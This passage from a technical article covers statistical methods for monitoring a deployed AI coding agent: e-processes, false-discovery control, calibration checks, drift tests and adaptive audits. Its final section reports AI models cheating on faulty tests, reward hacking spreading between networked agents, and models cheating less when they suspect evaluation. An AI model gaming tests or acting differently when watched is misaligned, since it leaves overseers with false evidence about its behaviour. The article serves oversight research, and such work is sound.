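Companies that don't want their error bound to grow with time have two alternatives.

**Thresholds that rise with time** limit the FDR at every fixed date. A Shiryaev–Roberts statistic has an expected value of at most *t* after *t* normal days, so the team can divide each behaviour's statistic by *t* to get an e-value, then apply e-BH. For ten behaviours and a 5% limit, the threshold on day *t* is 200*t*/*r*. It reaches the e-d-BH threshold after exactly a year and then keeps rising. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) introduces this rule as SHEREF. In the second experiment above, SHEREF had listed 80% of the 50 changes after 68 observations, nine sooner than e-d-BH. But its guarantee doesn't cover a report at the first alarm. With no changes, its FDR was 0.15% at observation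 400 and 5.9% at the first alarm, and the excess over 5% could be larger elsewhere.

**Weighted e-processes** limit the FDR at every stopping time, with no end date. A new game still begins every day, but all the games share a single dollar. If the game that begins on day *j* gets a share $w_j$, and the shares add up to 1, the total is an e-process:

$$E_t=\sum_{j\le t} w_j\prod_{s=j}^{t}L_s+\sum_{j>t}w_j.$$

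The second sum is the money for games that haven't begun. The team applies e-BH with the ordinary thresholds, which are 200/*r* for ten behaviours and a 5% limit. If nothing changes, the chance of ever reporting anything is then at most 5%, so the ARL is infinite, as the impossibility result requires.

The drawback is that late games begin with very little money. With shares of 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)), the game that begins on day 180 gets 1/32,580 of a dollar, so its bets must multiply the stake by about 6.5 million. The next table compares the approximate delay in days for the first behaviour to change, with the same daily bet as before. The delays are based only on the game that begins on the day of the change.

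| Change on | e-d-BH, budget for one year | Rising threshold | Weighted e-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| Day 30 | 29 | 24 | 32 |
| Day 180 | 29 | 28 | 41 |

After ten years, the delay would be about 35 days with the rising threshold and 57 with the weighted e-process. An ordinary e-process would take years.

Dividing the shares more evenly reduces the delay for late changes. Liu and colleagues use shares that shrink almost as slowly as possible while still adding up to 1, which would cut the 41 days to about 37. On photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, their detector needed a median of 51 images to detect the change, compared with 245 for the earlier detector that doesn't restart. They also prove that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm has to stay below a fixed limit, the delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time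 before the change, even for a detector that knows the distributions before and after the change exactly.

### Choosing between them

The choice depends mainly on what triggers a report. Rising thresholds are enough if the company reviews the ten behaviours on the first day of each quarter, whatever the statistics look like. They are also the fastest option in the first year after a very early start. If an alarm triggers the report, the company needs one of the other two methods.

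For the coding agent, an alarm leads to an investigation that takes one person perhaps a day. One false investigation every 20 years is negligible, and a guarantee that there will probably never be one isn't worth an extra 12 days' delay in detecting a change that happens on day 180. So e-detectors with an EOP limit fit best, and most companies could accept a looser limit. Allowing one false alarm a year on average would lower the e-d-Bonferroni threshold from 73,000 to 3,650 and the delay from 29 days to about 21. A weighted e-process makes sense when the response is very costly or hard to reverse, such as withdrawing the agent from all customers.

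e-d-BH identifies changed behaviours sooner than e-d-Bonferroni when behaviours change together, as they often will after a model update. If each alarm leads to a separate investigation, the number of false alarms matters more than the proportion of alarms that are false, which favours e-d-Bonferroni.

### After an alarm

What the company should do with the statistic after an alarm depends on what the investigation finds.

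If the alarm was false, the company can reset that behaviour's evidence to zero and continue monitoring. The ARL is then the average time between false alarms, as *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) describes for a rule that restarts after each one. The budget of e-d-Bonferroni still holds with restarts. In each run between two restarts, the threshold *b* times the probability of a false alarm is at most the expected length of the run. Adding up the runs gives at most *t*/*b* expected false alarms per behaviour in *t* normal days. For ten behaviours with a threshold of 73,000, that is at most 0.05 a year in total, however many restarts there are. The FDR of e-d-BH can't be added up so simply. Dandapanthula and Ramdas limit the errors on the list at the time of the report, and they point out that permanently removing reported streams, or allowing repeated changes, would require accounting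 for errors further.

If the change was real and the company has repaired it, the company needs to reset the evidence to zero. Suppose the repair comes 14 days after the alarm, when the evidence is about 200 times the threshold. Without a reset, the evidence would take about 16 normal days to fall below the threshold, and the behaviour would stay on the list all that time although nothing was wrong. A reset never causes a false alarm by itself, because it only discards evidence. But if the repair failed, the company would have to wait another 29 days to find out, so it should also test the repair directly, for instance by rerunning the tasks on which the agent misbehaved.

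Sometimes the change is real but acceptable. A new model may write longer programs and get slightly higher scores on all of them. The old normal period is now the wrong comparison, and a reset alone would lead to the same alarm a month later. The company has to collect data from a new normal period. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* warns that other guarantees calibrated before the change may also need to be suspended and rebuilt.

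A short normal period makes the new detector less sensitive. Liu and colleagues rank each new value against a fixed reference set and reduce every bet's payoff to allow for errors in that ranking. In the simplest version, with a 5% chance that the allowance is too small, the allowance is 17.5 percentage points for 60 reference days. Evidence for an increase grows only if new days rank above 67.5% of the reference days on average, instead of 50%. With a year of reference days, that threshold falls to 57%. Adding new days to the reference set as they arrive would enlarge the set, but after a change the new days would soon look normal.

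Adding an eleventh behaviour raises the e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni thresholds from 73,000 to 80,300. Lee and colleagues avoid such adjustments by setting the threshold for the largest number of streams that will ever be active at once. Their rule allows streams to leave after an alarm and new ones to join, as long as the decision doesn't use future data. It keeps the FDR of each day's new reports within the limit at every fixed date. A company that expects to have 15 monitors eventually could set its thresholds for 15 from the start. With the daily bet, this would delay an alarm by about one day.

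## Testing whether the guarantee holds in deployment

All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about sessions that haven't happened yet. To find out whether the assumptions hold, the company has to compare the promised error rates with what its monitors actually do. Five checks, in this order, cover most of what can go wrong:

| Check | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|
| Run the whole system on harmless sessions that nobody used for calibration | It interrupts more of them than the budget allows |
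| Count false alarms by monitor | One monitor is far above its limit, or has gone silent |
| Count sessions with a false alarm from any monitor | The combined rate exceeds 1%, or the alarms come in bursts |
| Review a sample of sessions without an alarm | Reviewers find violations that a monitor should have caught |
| Recalibrate after any change of model, prompt or monitor | At the old thresholds, harmless sessions set off more or fewer alarms than before |

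### Held-out harmless sessions

The first check should use sessions that are more recent than the calibration sessions and, if possible, from different users and projects. If the team splits one month's sessions at random, the same projects end up in both halves, and the check will miss any problem that appears only with new projects.

The system passes if an exact binomial bound puts its false alarm rate below the limit with 95% confidence. The smallest test allows no false alarms and, like calibration, needs 299 sessions for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. Many good systems would fail it. A system with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing the 299-session test. The next table shows how many sessions give a good system at least an 80% chance of passing.

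| True false alarm rate | False alarms allowed | Sessions, 1% limit | Sessions, 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the limit | 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| Half the limit | 12 | About 1,940 | About 19,440 |
| Four fifths of the limit | About 120 | About 14,000 | About 140,000 |

A system whose error rate is exactly at its limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, however large the test. So a team that calibrates close to a 1% limit can show that the rate isn't far above 1%, but not that it is below 1%.

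The team only needs to label the sessions that raise an alarm. Because 99.9% of the coding agent's sessions are harmless, dividing the number of false alarms by the number of all sessions closely approximates the false alarm rate. The company handles 140,000 sessions in four weeks, and 54 alarms a day add up to about 1,500 reviews. These reviews have to happen anyway because each alarm pauses a session. If reviewers dismiss a real alarm, the false alarm rate looks slightly too high. This is safer than accepting a false alarm as real, which would make the rate look too low and hide a problem.

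### A sound correction with bad inputs

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) shows what can happen when a team skips this check or has too little data for calibration. Its monitors track five statistics of a language model's internal activity during training, in order to stop the run if training starts to damage the model. Most of these statistics measure how many directions the activity spreads over. When Wang trained a small model repeatedly on the same eight examples, this spread increased, even though the model's loss on held-out text (a measure of prediction error) ended 75% above that of a healthy run. Damage is usually assumed to reduce the spread, and a monitor that checked only for a decrease would have rated the worst model as the healthiest.

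Wang therefore used CUSUM to test each of the five statistics in both directions, for ten tests in total. The target was a false alarm in at most 5% of healthy runs, so by the union bound each test could have a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Wang trained three models normally for 300 steps, then continued each for another 600 steps in four ways, one healthy and three damaging. Wang set the thresholds using the healthy continuations of two models and tested them on the third, rotating so that each model was held out once.

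The ten tests together detected every kind of damage in every model within 10 to 60 steps, but they raised a false alarm in all three held-out healthy runs, after 60, 460 and 450 steps. They also gave little early warning, since in eight of nine cases they raised the alarm no sooner than a simple check of the loss on held-out text, which gave no false alarms.

The union bound was valid, but two calibration runs can't establish a rate of 0.5%, because the share of runs with a false alarm can only be 0, one half or 1. By the earlier sample size rule, a single test at 0.5% needs 598 healthy runs, while joint calibration on the highest value across all ten tests would need only 59. At the speeds Wang reports, those 59 runs would have taken less than a day on one graphics card.

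Each healthy run provided about 60 measurements, but these helped little because healthy runs differed from one another more than measurements within a run did. Even thresholds of 12 to 20 standard deviations weren't high enough. A company that calibrates on thousands of sessions from two customers could have the same problem.

A synthetic check makes the failure easier to see. Wang simulated twelve independent channels and set each threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms on two calibration series. On new data, the channels had false alarm rates of 4% to 58%, and together they had a rate of 98.5%. This is about what exchangeability predicts. A new series is equally likely to have the highest, middle or lowest peak of the three, so it exceeds both calibration series a third of the time. For twelve independent channels, the combined rate averages

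$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{12}\approx 99.2\%.$$

Anytime-valid methods wouldn't have prevented this. As Wang points out, they too need a correct description of healthy data.

### Alarm counts, separately and together

For the second check, the team compares each monitor's false alarms with its own limit. In the coding agent's budget, a moderate monitor is allowed 2.5 false alarms a day, or 70 in four weeks. If it runs exactly at its limit and sessions are independent, it will raise more than 92 in four weeks about one time in 200. Applying the same one-in-200 standard to all ten monitors keeps the chance of wrongly suspecting any of them to about 5%, by the Bonferroni correction.

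A monitor that raises no alarms also needs attention. Even at a third of its limit, a moderate monitor would go a week without a false alarm only 0.3% of the time. The monitor may have stopped producing scores. Leong found that reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer, can use up their output allowance before they give a score. With an allowance of 16 tokens (word fragments), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid score in 100 attempts each. Software that records an empty reply as a default score hides this failure. If the default is low, the monitor raises no false alarms but also catches nothing. The team should count invalid replies separately and regularly give each monitor a test violation it is known to catch.

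The third check counts sessions with at least one false alarm. This number can't exceed the sum of the monitors' separate counts unless the records contain a mistake. If it is close to the sum, the monitors' false alarms rarely overlap, and a joint threshold set by assuming more overlap may now be too low.

Daily variation in the number of false alarms shows whether sessions are independent. If they are, and false alarms average 50 a day, the standard deviation of the daily count is about 7. If the standard deviation is 20, the variance is eight times what independence predicts, and the first check needs roughly eight times as many sessions as the table gives.

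A team that repeats these checks every week can avoid inflating the test's error rate by using an e-process to test the null hypothesis that the false alarm rate is at most 1%. If the team bets on a rate of 2%, each false alarm doubles the evidence and each session without one reduces it by about 1%. At a true rate of 2%, the evidence reaches 100 after about 1,200 sessions, or a quarter of a day. Detecting a rate of 1.2% takes about five days, even if the team bets on exactly that rate. As with flags within a session, false alarms that come in bursts can trigger this test.

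### Sessions without an alarm

The fourth check is for missed violations, which are far harder to find. On the sample day, one of the 4,946 sessions without an alarm contained a violation. At that rate, a team that reviews 100 such sessions a day at random would find a missed violation about every seven weeks.

Reviewing the highest-scoring unflagged sessions first is more efficient. In the normal model, 73% of missed violations score just below the threshold, among the top 1% of harmless scores for their monitor. About 445 harmless sessions a day fall in this range across the ten monitors. The team would review about 610 sessions for each violation it finds, instead of nearly 5,000.

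The low scores still need a random sample, because a violation that a monitor doesn't recognise at all will look like an ordinary session. To estimate the total, the team divides the number of violations it finds in each group by the share of that group it reviewed. Suppose it reviews a tenth of the high-scoring sessions and 1% of the rest, about 90 a day. In four weeks it finds two violations in the first group and one in the second. The estimate is then

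$$\frac{2}{0.1}+\frac{1}{0.01}=120$$

missed violations. Without the one low-scoring case it would be 20, so the estimate is very uncertain. But that one case matters more than the exact total, because it suggests that a monitor may be blind to a whole type of violation.

A team can also test a monitor on violations that people found by other means. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the verdicts of a monitor for cheating in its evaluations with a set of cheating cases that people had identified. It still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, which is justified because the cases people find may be easier to detect.

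### Recalibration and drift

The fifth check is to recalibrate whenever the company changes the model, its instructions or a monitor, because a small shift in scores can have a large effect on false alarms. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution and a new model raises them all by half a standard deviation. A monitor calibrated to interrupt 0.1% of harmless sessions will then interrupt 0.48%. If this happens to all ten monitors, the system could interrupt 240 harmless sessions a day instead of 50. The team can measure this effect before release by running the new version on recent tasks and recording the alarms without acting on them.

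Some changes come without notice, such as when customers start using the agent for a different kind of work. Past and new sessions are then no longer exchangeable. A new session is more or less likely to rank near the top than was assumed in calibration, so the false alarm guarantee no longer applies.

A conformal test martingale can detect such drift. The team computes a p-value for each new session by ranking its highest score among those of earlier sessions. If sessions are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 (with ties broken at random). The team starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − *p* after each session. This factor averages 1 if sessions are exchangeable and more than 1 if new scores tend to be high. By Ville's inequality, the evidence value has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 if nothing has changed.

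The trouble is that this test reacts to any change, including harmless ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, correct for changes in the mix of inputs. Suppose Python projects rise from 50% to 80% of the coding agent's traffic. A calibration session from a Python project then gets a relative weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and any other session gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If $w_i$ are these weights, scaled to add up to 1 over the calibration sessions and the new one, the weighted p-value is

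$$p=\sum_i w_i\left(\mathbf 1\{s_i>s_{\text{new}}\}+U\,\mathbf 1\{s_i=s_{\text{new}}\}\right),$$

where $s_i$ is a session's score and *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. In practice, a classifier learns the weights by trying to tell old inputs from new ones. A second martingale watches only the inputs. It decides when the reweighting starts, and comparing the two martingales helps to find the cause:

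| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts | Quiet | The mix of inputs changed, and the weights correct for it |
| Reacts | Alarm | The mix changed too much to correct |
| Quiet | Alarm | The same kinds of input now give different results |

Prinster and colleagues tested this on prediction models for tables and images. In one test they brightened some of the images. With slight brightening and more than half of the images unchanged, the ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH adapted. With severe brightening and only 30% unchanged, WATCH raised an alarm too. They also measured how many observations it took to detect a harmful change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%:

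| Data | WATCH | Test that tracks prediction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast as tracking errors on all three datasets. The ordinary martingale was just as fast as WATCH, so the weighting helps only by avoiding unnecessary alarms. With restarts and an average run length of 20,000, WATCH's advantage over tracking errors was much smaller, and on bicycle rentals it disappeared.

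None of these tests involved agent monitors, for which the weights may be hard to learn. Leong tried a similar reweighting on four safety classifiers, and it failed without warning on three of them. The old and new inputs were so easy to tell apart that every weight fell to the minimum allowed value, which is the same as not reweighting. Reducing the inputs to 32 dimensions helped considerably for one type of change. A team that uses such weights should check that they vary.

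#### Monitoring stated probabilities

Some monitors report a probability, such as a 30% chance that a session contains a violation. Such a monitor is "calibrated" in a second sense if violations occur in 30% of those sessions. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) gives an anytime-valid test for changes in this kind of calibration. The test records where each outcome falls in the model's predicted distribution, ranks that position among the earlier ones, and bets on the ranks. Like the weighted e-processes for monitoring with no end date, it divides the initial dollar among all possible starting times.

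Farran ran it on 10,000 simulated streams, with a change after 2,500 observations and a 5% limit on false alarms. It gave a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the inputs and spread. An older method, ADWIN, detected the change sooner in every case and gave a false alarm in only 0.9% of streams, but its error bound doesn't cover an unlimited stream. Four other common detectors, at their default settings, gave false alarms in over 90% of streams.

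Farran's method has drawbacks for a company that plans to monitor for years. It becomes slow to raise an alarm after a long quiet period, and it also raises an alarm when calibration improves. It needs true outcomes, which the company has only for sessions that people review.

#### The drift monitor's share of the budget

A drift alarm that only starts an investigation doesn't interrupt anyone, so it uses none of the 1% session budget, but it needs a share of the yearly budget for false reports. The company already tracks ten behaviours. If it also adds a drift monitor for each of its ten monitors, the e-d-Bonferroni threshold doubles from 73,000 to 146,000. With the same daily bet as before, this delays each alarm by about two days.

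A drift alarm that pauses the whole agent also interrupts harmless sessions. A 5% chance per year of one false pause that lasts a day would interrupt an average of 250 harmless sessions a year. That is only 1.4% of the 18,250 that the session budget allows, but a false pause would stop all 4,995 harmless sessions that day.

### Audits on chosen cases

Random samples contain so few violations that the team will also want to test its monitors on cases it chooses. After a monitor misses a violation, a tester naturally tries similar cases and stops when the answer seems clear. Ordinary p-values aren't valid for such a test, because the tester's choices depend on earlier results.

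Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-processes instead. The auditor may choose any group of cases at each step, as long as the case itself is a random draw from that group. The method tests two null hypotheses:

- **No failure mode exists.** The system meets a target on every group of cases above a certain size. Strong evidence against this shows that the system has a weakness.
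- **This auditor will find a failure mode.** From some point within a fixed budget of cases, the auditor will choose only groups on which the system falls below the target. Strong evidence against this shows that the system has passed this particular audit.

Suppose a monitor must catch at least 95% of each kind of violation it checks for. To test the first hypothesis, the auditor bets on a catch rate of 80%. Each miss multiplies the evidence by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each catch multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. At a 5% error limit, the evidence has to reach 20, so three misses in the first nine cases are enough to reject the hypothesis.

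Passing takes much longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the second hypothesis can do better than chance before the auditor has used up the budget, because the auditor might still find a weakness with the remaining cases. After that, with a bet on a catch rate of 99%, each catch multiplies the evidence by 1.04, so the monitor needs 73 catches in a row to pass, and each miss adds 39 more. Both tests can use the full 5% error limit, because the two null hypotheses can't both be true.

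In experiments, 15 to 25 cases were often enough to prove a failure when the auditor already knew the weak spot, but it needed more when it had to learn where to look. Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system's agreement with human readers was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with the lowest agreement.

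In the same experiments, weak audits that sampled evenly from known groups often passed systems that did have a failure mode. That result is correct for the second hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the system is robust. An adaptive audit also doesn't estimate the average miss rate, because the auditor looks for hard cases. The team still needs the random sample of unflagged sessions to estimate that rate.

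### Strategic behaviour

The guarantees on false alarms and misses differ most when someone tries to avoid detection. A false alarm guarantee covers only harmless sessions. An attacker, or an agent that conceals a violation, changes other sessions, so the threshold's false alarm rate stays the same. This holds as long as nobody tampers with the calibration data and the harmless sessions don't change in response.

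A miss guarantee covers only violations like those in the calibration set. Someone who adapts to the monitor has a strong incentive to commit different ones, so adding more old violations to the set wouldn't help.

Violations in tests are a doubtful substitute for violations in deployment if the model behaves differently when tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. That doesn't prove that its behaviour changed, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found such a change in a small experiment with another model. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when it was told that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous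 version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls these single-task results very tentative.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI, finds that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. A miss rate from last year's model is therefore poor evidence about this year's. For the coding agent, the company should report each miss rate with the date, the model version and the set of test violations, and should not present it as a guarantee. It should also set the false alarm thresholds using real sessions, because harmless test sessions may differ from real ones too.

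Violations may also depend on one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, and told them not to cheat. In networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' code, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Neighbours could be alike for other reasons, but separate experiments that controlled what the agents saw confirmed that seeing a cheat causes more cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all cheats but left them visible in the shared record, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

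The effect wasn't universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and no agent cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Still, Vaid's results give good reason not to treat sessions as independent when agents can see one another's work. The coding agent's five violations a day could be an average of many quiet days and a few large outbreaks. If the 59 violations needed to support a 5% miss limit all came from one outbreak, most of them might be copies of the same cheat, and catching all 59 would be weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one. It would be safer to count each group of agents with a shared record as one example, as Gao did with task templates.
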